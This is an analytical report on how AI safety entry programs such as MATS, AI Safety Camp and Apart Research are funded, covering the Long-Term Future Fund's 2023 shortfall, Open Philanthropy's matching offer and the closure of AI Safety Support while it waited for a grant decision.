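# Funding concentration, the Long-Term Future Fund's 2023 shortfall and the fragility of AI safety entry programs

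## How entry programs into AI safety are paid for

AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems, especially very capable ones, from doing serious harm. Many people come into the field through entry programs, which include courses, camps, hackathon series, fellowships and support services. These programs often give newcomers a first research project. A small number of charitable donors pay for most of this. For years most of the money came from Open Philanthropy (Coefficient Giving since November 2025), the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). In 2023 the LTFF had less money than it wanted to grant, and some programs closed or ran on unpaid work. People in the field disagree about how much relying on a few funders was to blame, and about whether the danger has passed.

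This report often refers to four programs. MATS runs twelve-week research fellowships in Berkeley, in London and online under established researchers, and has had 446 fellows over four years. AI Safety Camp forms online teams whose members spend about three months on a research project alongside a degree or job. Apart Research holds weekend hackathons around the world and admits promising participants to longer remote fellowships. AI Safety Support helped newcomers enter the field and paid the $12,000 stipends that MATS offered its summer 2025 fellows.

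### What the money buys

The cheapest way to run such a program is to pay only two organisers. AI Safety Camp priced that version of its tenth edition at $58,000: two people for four months at $7,000 a month each, plus $2,000 for software. The organisers would help the teams start but not support them afterwards. The camp priced the normal version at $313,000. This included $126,000 for three organisers for six months, who could support teams throughout, and $185,000 for stipends, based on a guess of 40 research leads at $1,500 each and 120 team members at $1,000 each. Stipend costs grow with the number of participants, and stipends are also the first thing an organiser can cut. For its eleventh edition, the camp offered stipends only to people who said the money would help their work.

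Apart Research's costs are different because it keeps a permanent team. Its twelve-month budget in 2025 was $954,800, including $691,200 for eight full-time staff. Most of the rest was for travel, conferences and research software. MATS is one of the more expensive programs because its fellows work full-time and mostly in person. For the summer of 2026, it offered each fellow a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 of compute (hired processor time for training and running AI models), along with housing, meals and travel. For the autumn, it offered a monthly stipend of $5,000 and a compute budget of $8,000 a month. In-person fellows also need office space. The stipend and compute for one summer fellow came to $27,000, nearly half the cost of AI Safety Camp's entire bare-bones edition.

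These programs have little to sell. Participants are often students or people thinking of leaving a secure job, and a fee would put off the people the organisers hope to attract. The laboratories and nonprofits that later hire them benefit, but an employer has little reason to pay for training someone who may go to work elsewhere. Coefficient Giving (2025) makes this argument more generally about early-stage research and policy advocacy, saying that their benefits spread so widely that hardly anyone can earn money by providing them. Apart Research is a partial exception. It lets other organisations commission hackathons and fellowships on topics they care about, and the cloud company Lambda Labs has given each Apart team $5,000 of compute, but Apart still had to ask donors for a full year's budget in 2025.

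### The funders

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Its staff look for grants worth making in fields from malaria to farm animal welfare, and Good Ventures supplies most of the money. By the time it changed its name to Coefficient Giving, it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away over $4 billion and had started advising other donors.

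EA Funds is a group of donation funds that grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good. One of them, the LTFF, pooled donations from individuals and larger funders and made small grants, mostly to individuals and new projects. EA Funds counts more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million, or a little over $40,000 each on average. The fund's managers announced its closure in 2026, and EA Funds opened a Transformative AI Fund with a new team and a similar remit.

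The SFF runs grant rounds funded mainly by Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer and co-founder of Skype. The FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic arm of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX, lasted only from February to November 2022. *Future Fund*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's reference pages, puts its grants at around $100 million. When FTX collapsed, the fund's staff resigned and warned in an open letter that the fund would probably be unable to honour many grants it had promised, according to Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022).

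The survey *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, last updated in January 2025, reports that Open Philanthropy spent about $46 million on AI safety in 2023, the SFF about $30 million and the LTFF roughly $4.3 million. These sums cover the whole field, and entry programs got only part of them. The survey also gives the median AI safety grant over each funder's history, which was $257,000 at Open Philanthropy, $100,000 at the SFF and $25,000 at the LTFF. Someone who wanted to try out a first workshop or spend a few months learning needed a grant of the LTFF's size. EA Funds argues that a first $25,000 often decides whether a pilot runs, and that many institutional funders do not make grants that small.

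### From application to payment

To get a grant from the SFF's main 2026 round, a nonprofit project such as a small camp needs charity status or a fiscal sponsor. A fiscal sponsor is an existing charity that receives the grant on the project's behalf, keeps the accounts and is responsible for how the project spends the money. Sponsors charge for this. Apart Research set aside $47,600, about 5% of its budget, for its sponsor, Ashgro. The LTFF could also pay individuals directly, so newcomers could avoid this step, though its managers found such grants legally awkward.

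The camp's application was due by 22 April, according to the SFF's *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*. To be sure of a place in the round, it also needed a "speculation grant", an early award that one of the fund's appointed speculators could approve up to 6 May. These grants usually reach an organisation within a month of approval, so they also serve as a small advance. Six evaluators, whom the SFF calls recommenders, then read the main-track applications and discuss and compare them over several meetings, using a program that simulates how the money would be divided. They recommend amounts, but the funder makes the final decision, according to *SFF’s “S-process” for making grant recommendations*.

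Whether the camp gets any money depends on the funding bar, the lowest expected value at which a funder will make a grant. A funder with a fixed budget can rank its applications and fund them in order until the money runs out, and the last grant it makes then marks the bar. The bar therefore rises when the budget shrinks or more good applications arrive, so a camp can be turned down with the same plan that was funded a year earlier. Organisers also find it hard to tell beforehand whether they will clear the bar. Coefficient Giving estimates cost-effectiveness for some of its causes, but it finds formal calculation less useful for goals such as lowering the chance of catastrophe, where its staff rely more on qualitative comparison and ranking.

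The SFF expected to announce its recommendations in September and to pay before the end of the year. Applicants would therefore wait about five months for an answer and up to eight for the money, which fits the fund's own estimate of six to eight months for a round.

A grant may also come with conditions. General support is money an organisation can spend as it sees fit, such as the $4 million that Open Philanthropy gave the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, in 2023. Restricted money is for a stated purpose. AI Safety Camp had $99,000 left from the SFF for its ninth edition, but all of it was earmarked for participants' stipends, and there was nothing for the organisers' salaries. Matching funds are conditional on other donations. The funder promises to add a set sum for each dollar that others give, usually up to a cap. The SFF later offered to match donations to AI Safety Camp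 dollar for dollar, with up to $50,000 still to claim by the end of March 2026, so the organisers had to raise another $50,000 to collect it all.

Organisers have to apply for funding again after about a year, or after a single edition of the program, when they compete with a new set of applicants and perhaps face new evaluators.

### Where a program is exposed

The weak point in this arrangement is runway, the time an organisation can operate on the money it already holds. If a camp starts January with twelve months of funding and its main funder keeps to the SFF's calendar, the organisers must apply in April, when the year's first participants may not yet have finished a project or found a job. If the funder says no in September, the camp has about three months of money left. Even if a second funder said yes, a decision that also took six to eight months would bring money between the end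 of March and the end of May, leaving three to five months with no salaries. Dividing runway by decision time gives a rough count of how many funders a program can try in sequence. With twelve months of money, a program can try one funder if decisions take eight months, or six if they take two.

Organisers can shorten the wait by applying to several funds at once, if that many will consider them. They can also keep reserves, but a funder choosing among many needy applicants may see little reason to pay for a group's savings. In practice, programs have little money to spare. In the twelve months before its 2025 appeal, Apart Research had raised about $680,000, which would cover eight and a half months of its proposed budget, and its existing funding was due to run out that June. The minimum it needed to keep its research and events going was $238,700, which would cover three months, less than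 half the length of an SFF round. When an organisation runs out of money, only the organisers' own savings remain. While running their ninth edition without funds, AI Safety Camp's organisers wrote, "We have no personal runway left to do this again."

Funding delays can do damage even when a grant is approved. EA Funds points out that applicants who cannot get money in time may settle for a PhD or a secure job that does less good. Organisers with rent to pay face the same choice, and may have taken another job by the time a grant arrives.

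### Money, channels and judgment

People who say that AI safety funding is concentrated may mean any of three things. One is that the money comes from few donors. This is easy to underestimate because funds give to one another. According to the *Overview*, about 40% of the LTFF's funding in 2022 came from Open Philanthropy. Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) shows that the LTFF had applied to the SFF in 2021 for a grant of $1 million to $1.5 million. A program with grants from Open Philanthropy, the LTFF and the SFF therefore had fewer independent sources of money than its accounts would suggest.

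Channels are concentrated when few funds accept applications from a given kind of program, however much money donors have. AI Safety Camp's organisers said that, apart from one brief request in early 2023, they had not applied to Open Philanthropy, because its grant programs were for individuals, university courses and highly selected young people, and the camp was none of these. The LTFF mattered more as a channel than its size would suggest. *Closing the LTFF*, its managers' 2026 announcement, describes the fund as a well-known place where individuals with early-stage projects could apply at any time without an introduction.

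Decisions are also concentrated in a few evaluators, even though there are several funds. AI Safety Camp's organisers reported that the same person had evaluated them for both the SFF and the LTFF, that he had been too busy, and that he guessed he was not very interested in most of their projects. If that account is right, applying to both funds did not get the camp an independent second assessment. In 2023 the chairs of the LTFF and its sister fund for community-building also worked at Open Philanthropy, though EA Funds was trying to end this overlap.

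These three can change independently, so fixing one may not fix the others. Manifund, an online funding platform, gives each of several AI safety experts a budget of $100,000 or more to grant independently. This spreads grant decisions across more people, but the budgets could all come from one donor. Coefficient Giving's plan to open its funds to outside donors does roughly the reverse, since it brings in more money but leaves the decisions to the same grantmaking staff.

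A single figure can express how concentrated a program's support is. The effective number of funders is one divided by the sum of the funders' squared shares:

N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

If four funds each give $250,000 to a program with a $1 million budget, the squared shares add up to 0.25 and N, the inverse of that sum, is 4. If one fund gives $700,000 and the others give $100,000 each, the sum is 0.52 and N falls to 1.9, so on this measure the program is slightly worse off than with two equal funders. For the 2023 totals of Open Philanthropy, the SFF and the LTFF, treated as three separate funders, N is about 2.1.

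The effective number of funders depends on whether one counts funds, donors or evaluators. If two of the four equal funds in the earlier example get all their money from the same donor, the donors' shares are 50%, 25% and 25%, and there are effectively 2.7 donors. If one evaluator also decides for three of the four funds, the evaluators' shares of the decisions are 75% and 25%, and there are effectively 1.6 evaluators. The program's accounts would show four grants of $250,000 in every case.

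## The Long-Term Future Fund's shortfall in 2023

In 2020 the LTFF received 211 applications and made 34 grants totaling about $1.3 million. Between March 2022 and March 2023 it received 878 applications and made 263 grants totaling about $9.1 million, according to *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* (2023), a post by the fund managers Linchuan Zhang and Caleb Parikh. The average grant fell slightly, from about $38,000 to $34,600. Total grantmaking grew because the fund received about four times as many applications and accepted 30% of them, up from 16%.

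Applications rose partly because Asya Bergal, who became the LTFF's chair in February 2021, replaced its three annual rounds with rolling applications. The fund received an average of 35 applications a month in the second half of 2021, 69 a month in 2022 and 90 a month in early 2023. Its staff did not grow to match. Most managers worked on the fund for three to ten hours a week alongside another job, and Parikh was the only full-time employee of EA Funds, which also ran three other funds.

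The LTFF's grants rose from about $110,000 a month in 2020 to roughly $760,000 a month in 2022–23, so by early 2023 it needed far more money than it had needed a few years before.

### The FTX collapse and the grants on hold

The LTFF was growing fast when FTX collapsed in November 2022. In August 2023, EA Funds reported that donations to the LTFF and to its sister fund for community-building, the EA Infrastructure Fund, had been falling for a year. It attributed some of the fall to weak cryptocurrency and technology shares, which had left donors with less to give. Zhang, posting as Linch (2023), attributed much of it to the FTX crash and the funding gaps it had opened at other organisations, which presumably turned to the same donors. Neither account gives a breakdown, so it is hard to separate the effect of FTX from that of the markets.

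The collapse also sent more applicants to the LTFF, because the closure of the FTX Future Fund left people without funding for their projects. But applications had been climbing well before November 2022, so the collapse caused only part of the increase.

The managers responded by raising the score an application needed to get funded. One manager scored each application from −5 to +5, other managers could add their own scores, and the LTFF made the grant if the average passed a threshold. That threshold was 2.0 before November 2022, 2.5 from then until July 2023, and 2.9 in August 2023. With a threshold of 2.5, the fund would have turned down 28% of the grants it had made earlier in 2022.

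Bergal based the increase to 2.5 on conditions across the whole field, estimating the new bar from the funding gaps she could see at other organisations and the money left to fill them. Zhang explained in a public Q&A he opened in September 2023 that the managers had already tried in 2021 and 2022 to keep the LTFF's bar close to Open Philanthropy's. In their report on grants from May 2023 to March 2024, Zhang, Parikh and colleagues attributed the later increases to the LTFF's own shortage of cash.

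Raising the bar mattered a great deal to newcomers because many of their applications were close to it. Zhang described a common borderline application in the 2023 post on marginal grants. A student or recent graduate of a leading university wants six to twelve months' pay to explore a research idea that a mentor likes but the fund's managers do not, or wants time to take an introductory course. The applicant shows some commitment and above-average ability, but nothing exceptional. Zhang thought the median such application would have just cleared the old bar of 2.0 and fallen a little short of 2.5.

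The same post lists invented grants, blended from real applications, to show donors what their money would buy. With about $1 million for six months, roughly what the LTFF then had in reserves and firm promises, the fund could still pay a physics PhD student $7,500 to spend four months moving into AI safety. It would need closer to $5 million to pay a new master's graduate $75,000 for nine months of work on safety evaluations with a senior researcher. The managers warned that their scores were imprecise except near the threshold, so the list gives only a rough idea of who would lose out and can't be used to count them.

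On 3 July 2023 the LTFF had $992,871 in reserve. It had spent an average of about $1 million a month from March to May, so it had about one month of runway, less than many of the programs that applied to it had. The managers put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants they had judged good enough to fund. They described the hold as temporary and expected to make several of the grants after raising more money.

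The LTFF's own policy left it little protection against a fall in donations. Its managers smoothed spending over a few months but generally did not save from one year to the next. When donations fell, they raised the bar for grants or sent applicants to other funders. In the post on marginal grants, they explained that they had no special expertise in when to spend, that they could not invest reserves as boldly as a foundation could, and that donors had complained in the past about funds that held on to money. These are fair reasons, but the policy meant that a drop in donations soon affected applicants.

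### The separation from Open Philanthropy

In August 2023 EA Funds announced that Open Philanthropy would stop giving the LTFF and the EA Infrastructure Fund a fixed grant. For six months it would instead match other people's donations two to one, up to $3.5 million per fund. It made no commitment beyond that but said it might offer another match, plausibly at a lower rate. The Infrastructure Fund had relied on Open Philanthropy for 84% of its funding in 2022, about twice the LTFF's share, according to Linch.

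The separation also covered staff. Bergal and Max Daniel, her counterpart at the Infrastructure Fund, both worked at Open Philanthropy, where they reported to Claire Zabel. Zabel also sat on the board of EA Funds' parent charity and met Parikh regularly to advise him. Daniel was to step down as chair on 2 August and Bergal in October. Parikh would meet a different board member from then on.

Parikh wrote that he and Open Philanthropy had both become keener on a visibly independent fund after the FTX Future Fund closed, and that Open Philanthropy's staff had approached him earlier in 2023 about steps towards it. He hoped that small projects would depend less on one funder, that people would feel freer to disagree with Open Philanthropy, and that EA Funds could back work that Open Philanthropy found less promising. As an example of Open Philanthropy's influence, he wrote that some fund managers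 had thought they should give its views more weight in their decisions than either he or the Open Philanthropy grantmaker who evaluated EA Funds thought necessary.

Zabel gave Open Philanthropy's reasons in a section of the same announcement. She wanted the funds to depend less on her organisation's opinion of them, and to have time to find other supporters while still funding strong applicants. A match would reduce that dependence because outside donors who had looked at the LTFF and liked it would decide how much Open Philanthropy paid. She also said that the match was not necessarily a strong endorsement, and that Open Philanthropy was trying to balance supporting other grantmakers, who might see what it missed, against keeping money for the projects it thought best. Linch added that Open Philanthropy wanted to limit the risk to its reputation from close ties with EA Funds.

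One reader of the announcement suspected a simpler motive. Open Philanthropy had raised its funding bar since the FTX collapse, and the LTFF might no longer meet it, in which case the match was a parting gift. Zabel's statement neither confirms this nor rules it out. She said that the funds had reasonable processes and had often supported valuable projects that Open Philanthropy had not found. But an organisation that wants to conserve money for its favourite projects has a reason to give less to someone else's fund, whatever it thinks about independence.

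A match also had an advantage for other donors. When Open Philanthropy topped up the LTFF with a fixed grant, it could respond to an extra $1 from the public by giving $1 less and spending it elsewhere, so an outside donor might add nothing to the LTFF's budget. Under the match, a donor's $1 brought in $2 that Zabel said would probably have gone to other longtermist grants, which fund work to protect people in the far future. The benefit of moving that $2 depended on how much better the donor thought the LTFF would use it.

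Open Philanthropy would not match money from any funder that gave the two funds more than $5 million a year combined, or that seemed to give more than $20 million a year to the wider field. Zabel feared that matching such money would make the funds more dependent on existing large donors. The rule appears to have excluded a funder as large as the SFF, so the LTFF could collect the match only by persuading smaller donors to give. Parikh said in the announcement that he had spent relatively little time cultivating donors until then.

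The separation was more complete for grant money than for staff costs. The LTFF could choose grants more freely after 2023, but it still relied on Open Philanthropy to help pay the staff who processed them. Open Philanthropy had paid EA Funds' entire operating budget in the year before the announcement. Its *EA Funds operating expenses 2025* (2025) records two more grants for the same purpose, totalling $602,000 and mostly for salaries. When *EA Funds and CEA are merging* announced the merger with the Centre for Effective Altruism, EA Funds was still receiving operating money from Open Philanthropy and expected that support to continue through the new parent.

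### The match and the size of the gap

The LTFF wanted to grant $1 million a month, or $6 million over the six months of the match. EA Funds expected donations of about $120,000 a month if nothing changed. Open Philanthropy would add $240,000 a month, bringing the total to $360,000. This left the fund $640,000 a month short of what it needed for projects its managers wanted to support, or $3.84 million over the six months.

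Since every donated dollar would bring two more, Parikh divided the gap by three and concluded that about $1.27 million in extra donations would close it. This overlooked the cap. If D is the amount donated over six months, in millions of dollars, the LTFF would receive

T = D + min(2D, 3.5)

so the match ran out once donors had given $1.75 million. After that, each dollar brought in only itself. Expected donations of $0.72 million plus the extra $1.27 million came to $1.99 million, which would have called for a match of $3.98 million. Open Philanthropy had promised $3.5 million at most. The LTFF would have ended up with $5.49 million, about half a million short of its target.

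Linch corrected this in the fundraising post that followed, which asked for about $2 million in extra donations. He applied the cap, which added about $500,000 to the request, and included $200,000 for the LTFF's share of EA Funds' running costs over six months, which brought the total need to $6.2 million. The small rest of the increase came from rounding expected donations down to $700,000. The LTFF had to cover the running costs partly because of the separation, since Open Philanthropy had been paying them.

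| Donated over six months | Match | Total | Per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.72M (expected without an appeal) | $1.44M | $2.16M | $0.36M |
| $1.1M (raised by 13 September) | $2.2M | $3.3M | $0.55M |
| $1.99M (the announcement's estimate of what was needed) | $3.5M | $5.49M | $0.92M |
| $2.7M (the corrected request, including running costs) | $3.5M | $6.2M | $1.03M |

All these gaps are measured against the managers' own target of $1 million a month, the amount they thought they could spend on projects above the funding bar they had adopted after November 2022. A stricter bar would have made the gap smaller. The expected $120,000 a month in donations would have covered all of the LTFF's grantmaking in 2020, even without matching funds.

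Whether the target was sensible depends on how good the unfunded projects were. Oliver Habryka, one of two managers quoted in the fundraising post, thought the next $1.3 million, match included, would fund some of the best grants he had seen as a grantmaker, partly because many MATS graduates had applied for money to continue their research. The other, Lawrence Chan, wanted to fund between a third and a half of a batch of AI safety applications he had just assessed, far more than the LTFF could afford. Both men were helping to raise money for the fund, which is a reason for caution. Habryka's account is more persuasive because he also expressed reservations about the LTFF and doubted the value of giving it more than about $2 million.

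### What applicants heard

The LTFF disclosed the hold in a public report on its grants but did not reliably tell the people affected. One commenter on the report had just spoken to an applicant who knew nothing about the hold, and the commenter suspected that it applied to them. Another commenter had applied at the end of April and emailed twice over four months without an answer. An EA Funds staff member apologised and sent that applicant an explanation. Two complaints are too few to establish how many people were in this position, but an applicant could wait all summer without learning that money was the reason.

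In the September session, Zhang said that when the managers had last checked, the median wait for applicants was about a month and the average about two months. He expected the funding shortage to lengthen these waits. The managers were holding some grants that fell between the old bar and the new one in case more money came in, and trying to place others with different funders, both of which took time. Zhang was also putting fundraising and public communication ahead of replies to applicants. EA Funds still promised on its website to answer within eight weeks, and typically within four.

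Ryan Carey, who took part in the session, called this a severe malfunction and asked whether donors should look elsewhere for an alternative to Open Philanthropy. Zhang largely accepted the criticism. Parikh did not, since he had heard similar complaints about Open Philanthropy, the SFF and others, and saw no sign that the LTFF was worse. He was right that the LTFF wasn't unusually slow, since an SFF round takes much longer, but SFF applicants know the timetable when they apply. A newcomer who has read that an LTFF decision takes eight weeks may turn down a job in the ninth because they expect an answer soon.

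Participants also asked why Open Philanthropy did not fund the best grants on hold, given that the LTFF's chair worked there. Habryka answered that Open Philanthropy lacked the staff. He estimated that its longtermist community-building team made 350 to 450 grants a year with seven or eight full-time people. The LTFF made about 250 a year with the equivalent of one and a half full-time people. Bergal, speaking for herself, said that Open Philanthropy had no open application process for direct AI safety research at that time and only one person working full-time on technical AI safety grants. She guessed that about 10% of the LTFF's higher-rated applicants had also applied to an Open Philanthropy program. Parikh added that Open Philanthropy did not want to commit to assessing every good application that the LTFF could not afford.

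These answers suggest that the hold was partly due to a shortage of staff time. Open Philanthropy had far more money than the LTFF needed, but it could not quickly assess hundreds of small requests from individuals. As Habryka pointed out, it could have used the LTFF's assessments and sent the LTFF a larger grant, but both organisations had just decided to end that arrangement.

One participant proposed that the LTFF publish its waiting list with the managers' scores, so that donors could bypass both funders and pay for individual projects directly. Parikh asked whether donors needed to know who the applicants were, and offered an invented example with the details changed. The participant wanted real projects, explaining that other platforms already listed plenty of applications but lacked endorsements from someone who had assessed them.

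The shortage also changed which fields received money. Zhang mentioned a recent decision to direct nearly all of the LTFF's funds to alignment, the part of AI safety that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. An applicant hoping to enter AI safety research therefore had a better chance of funding that summer than one with an equally good proposal on pandemics.

### The recovery

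By 13 September the LTFF had raised about $1.1 million, counting money in the bank and very firm promises. This was 50% more than Parikh had expected for the full six months. Matching funds brought the total to $3.3 million, or about $550,000 a month. Linch no longer considered the LTFF very short of money for that period, although it was still $450,000 a month below its target. He estimated that the money would cover everything on the $1 million list and about half of what the fund would add with $5 million, leaving the weaker projects waiting.

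By 21 December the LTFF had claimed its full $3.5 million match, which required at least $1.75 million from donors, so the fund received at least $5.25 million in total. The Infrastructure Fund had been offered the same terms but had claimed only $1.3 million by then, so the match alone does not explain the LTFF's recovery. Donors responded much more readily to the LTFF's appeal, perhaps because more of them wanted to fund AI safety.

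Zhang and colleagues report that the LTFF recommended grants worth $6.29 million from May 2023 to March 2024 and paid out $5.36 million for 141 of them. It accepted 159 of 825 applications, or 19%, compared with 30% in the year to March 2023. Payments averaged about $490,000 a month, just under half of the $1 million target.

The funding bar peaked around September 2023, and the grant dates fit this. The report's main list, which leaves out grants whose recipients wanted no public record, has eight grants worth about $165,000 for September and nineteen worth about $514,000 for October. Some of the October grants went to MATS fellows extending their research. The fund seems to have released a backlog after the money came in, though the report does not identify which grants had been on hold.

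Newcomers still received grants throughout the shortage, often very small ones. In June 2023 the LTFF gave one student $500 towards a laptop and another person $1,739 to study machine learning while working on an AI Safety Camp project. In December it gave WhiteBox Research $61,460 for nine months of a pilot training program in Manila. By the spring of 2024 the LTFF had recovered from its cash shortage, and its bar for funding was back to about where it stood in early 2023. The bar was still higher than in early 2022, before the FTX collapse.

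It is less clear why payments stayed so far below the target after the match had filled. Some of the money arrived late in the reporting period, and the fund had not yet paid some approved grants when the period ended. The managers may also have spent more cautiously. Zhang and colleagues hoped to find institutional donors and build a larger reserve, a sensible aim for a fund that had come within a month of running out of money. The LTFF had lost its chair and still depended on part-time assessors, which may also have slowed it.

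### An outside shock or a chosen change

The FTX collapse and the fall in share prices were outside the LTFF's control, but it agreed to give up its fixed grant from Open Philanthropy. When EA Funds announced this change, it warned that substantial funding gaps were likely and that it would have to reject promising applications. A rough calculation can estimate how much each of the three contributed.

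The LTFF's managers have given different figures for its 2022 grants ($10 million and $12 million) and for Open Philanthropy's share of its funding (40% and 45%). If spending roughly matched funding that year, Open Philanthropy gave between $4 million and $5.4 million, or $2 million to $2.7 million per half-year. The match would have brought in $1.44 million at the level of donations Parikh expected. Switching from the fixed grant to the match thus reduced the LTFF's expected income by $0.6 million to $1.3 million, or between a seventh and a third of the $3.84 million gap.

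Most of the rest came from other donors. By the same figures, they gave roughly $460,000 to $600,000 a month in 2022, and Parikh expected $120,000 a month from them in the second half of 2023. The comparison exaggerates the fall, because his forecast covered regular individual donors and the 2022 total probably included a few large gifts. Even so, the fund probably lost several times more from the drop in outside donations than from Open Philanthropy's change of terms.

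The outcome strengthens the case for the change. Open Philanthropy paid the full $3.5 million, more than the LTFF would have received in six months at the 2022 rate, and the prospect of tripling a gift probably helped attract donors. Over those six months, the match seems to have left the LTFF better off than a fixed grant of the old size would have. However, nobody could have known this in July, and Open Philanthropy might have reduced a fixed grant anyway after raising its own bar for funding.

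Open Philanthropy's change in funding did harm mainly because of its timing. The managers put grants on hold because they were unsure how much money they would have. They held one month's reserves, and Open Philanthropy, their largest supporter, was replacing a fixed grant with an amount that depended on other donors. They also had to start fundraising seriously while applications were at a record level and the chair was preparing to leave. Open Philanthropy could have continued its fixed grant until the LTFF found new donors, or paid part of the $3.5 million in advance. Either would have allowed the managers to release some of the held grants in July and give an answer to applicants who needed one that summer.

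## The view that dependence on a few funders closes sound programs

AI Safety Support was one of the applicants waiting for a decision from the LTFF in the summer of 2023, and it closed before getting one. Its closure is the clearest case for the view that a program worth funding can still close because the fund it relies on is slow or short of money.

Linda Linsefors, who also helped run AI Safety Camp, announced AI Safety Support in November 2020, and JJ Hepburn was running it when it closed. It mainly helped newcomers who had no contacts in the field, offering them conversations about where to start, free health coaching, a newsletter, a long page of links and a Slack group for people interested in alignment. It also acted as fiscal sponsor for other people's projects. According to EA Forum's *AI Safety Support (Organisation)*, by July 2022 it had received $200,000 from the SFF, $200,000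 from the FTX Future Fund and $25,000 from EA Funds. Those amounts give an effective number of funders of 2.2. The Future Fund closed that November, and without it the figure falls to 1.2.

### The closure of AI Safety Support

On 30 July 2023, Hepburn (2023) announced in *Shutting down AI Safety Support* that the organisation was on an indefinite pause. It had already been on pause for a while, and he wanted only to make this official. Lack of money was only part of the reason, and he was not looking for funding.

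When readers asked for more detail, he said that AI Safety Support had run out of money while waiting for the LTFF to decide on its application. A few days after his announcement, at the end of July or early in August, he found out that the LTFF had not decided because it was short of money itself. A few weeks earlier, he had been talking to someone who could have paid for a full year of the organisation's work. This person held back mainly because the LTFF had still not decided. They assumed the LTFF had plenty of money and so must have concerns they didn't know about.

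That conversation probably took place in late June or July. On 3 July the LTFF had about one month of spending left, so the donor was waiting for a fund that could barely pay for the grants it had already judged good enough. Hepburn does not say when he applied or when his money ran out, so the length of the wait is unknown.

Hepburn reasoned that the LTFF would already have rejected his application if it had fallen below the fund's normal bar. His reasoning fits the hold, which covered grants above the bar, but it is not conclusive because the fund was sometimes very slow even when it had money. If he was right, the LTFF thought his program worth funding while its silence was putting off another donor.

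### How waiting closes a program

Funding delays do harm when organisations run out of money while they wait. Asya Bergal, the LTFF's departing chair, admitted in *Reflections on my time on the Long Term Future Fund* that the fund had not stayed fast and reliable as applications multiplied. Half of its responses between January 2022 and April 2023 came within 29 days, but the average over its whole history was 54 days, so a minority of applicants must have waited far longer. If waiting times followed a lognormal distribution, a standard curve for data with a few very high values, that median and mean would imply that about 15% of applicants waited more than three months and 5% more than six. This estimate is rough because the two figures cover different periods and Bergal called the mean very unstable. Still, a fund can answer most applicants within a month and keep a few waiting longer than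 a small organisation's money lasts.

The damage from a delay also depends on what the organiser expects. Hepburn wrote in *Uncommon career advice*, a later collection of notes on careers and funding, that certainty matters more than speed. He would rather hear on day 85 after expecting an answer by day 90 than hear on day 35 after expecting one by day 30. Suppose a program has three months of money at its normal rate of spending and could run on half as much. If a funder warns its organisers that a decision will take five months, they can halve their spending at once and make the money last six. If they expect an answer within weeks and halve their spending only after two months, the money runs out at the end of the fourth month, a month before the decision.

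Published average response times do not remove this uncertainty. Hepburn asked what an applicant should do five days after the typical response time has passed, since the answer could come tomorrow or take just as long again. He lost sleep over when to send another follow-up email, because he did not want to seem pushy to the person who would decide whether he kept his job. An applicant with several possible funders would have less to lose by annoying one of them.

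When nobody explains a delay or a refusal, other people often assume that the program is bad. In January 2024, AI Safety Camp's organisers appealed for money in *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* (2024). Thomas Kwa replied that he saw an over 30% chance that funders had some good reason for declining to support the camp in its current form, and that he had no particular reason to believe in its current quality. He also asked whether anyone had written down the case against the camp. His guess was fair, but it shows how a program's lack of money can count against it when it asks someone new for funding.

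It is similarly unclear why funders turned down Arkose, a nonprofit that tried to draw experienced machine learning professionals into AI safety research and announced that it was closing for lack of funding. Between December 2023 and June 2025, its staff held one-to-one calls with 311 people, 78% of whom said that the first call had sped up their involvement. A commenter on *Arkose is closing* thought these figures suggested good work, accepted that funders have reasons not to explain every rejection, and regretted that outsiders couldn't learn more. People's own reports of being helped are weak evidence that they changed careers, as someone else on the page implied by asking whether Arkose had tracked what its contacts did next. Without the funders' reasons, an outsider can't tell whether Arkose failed a careful assessment or just missed a high bar.

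Hepburn thought such misreadings could also stop replacements from appearing. Suppose a funder rejects a project because someone else might do the same thing better. A second organiser plans a better version, but hears that the first project could not get money, concludes that funders do not want this kind of work, and never applies. Hepburn described this as a general pattern and named no project, so it is hard to say how often it happens.

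The donor who held back from AI Safety Support was making a similar, reasonable inference. Zhang's *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* describes disguised cases in which a central grantmaker turned down an application for reasons that outsiders could not see. In one, none of the LTFF's managers knew an academic's field, so Zhang asked around until he found a respected scientist in an adjacent field. Few private donors could make that check. Grantmakers also tend to keep what they learn private, since sharing it could discourage good applicants. A donor who picks from the projects a large fund has passed over may therefore end up with an unusual number that have hidden faults. However, other grantmakers or private donors later funded many of the projects in Zhang's examples, so a rejection by the main evaluator does not always deter others.

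Whether a delay should worry a donor depends on its cause, as an invented example shows. Suppose a donor starts by thinking there is a 20% chance that a program has a serious fault. The donor also believes that after three months the fund would still be undecided about 60% of faulty programs but only 10% of sound ones. On learning that the fund is undecided, the donor should raise the chance of a fault to

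(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 60%

If the donor also knows that the fund is short of money and is keeping 70% of sound programs waiting, 0.7 replaces 0.1 and the answer is 18%, slightly lower than where the donor started. The three months of silence, which were strong evidence against the program in the first case, are now slight evidence for it. Hepburn said that if he had known the LTFF's real position, he could have told the donor, which might have helped with both his own shortage and the LTFF's.

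This kind of deference also removes some of the protection that a second funder should provide. That summer, AI Safety Support had two possible sources of money to continue, a grant from the LTFF and a gift from the donor. But the donor was waiting for the LTFF's decision, so both depended on it.

The last step, when the organisers leave, is the hardest to reverse. The LTFF's shortage had eased by 13 September, just over six weeks after Hepburn's announcement, but this was too late for AI Safety Support. A reader who asked about the LTFF's decision and suggested Manifund was told that there had been no decision and that funding would not help at that point. Linsefors wrote that projects in general are hard to restart because people who don't get paid tend to quit and move on. A funder that recovers from a temporary shortage can't easily rehire a team that has dispersed, even if it can still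 pay its other applicants late.

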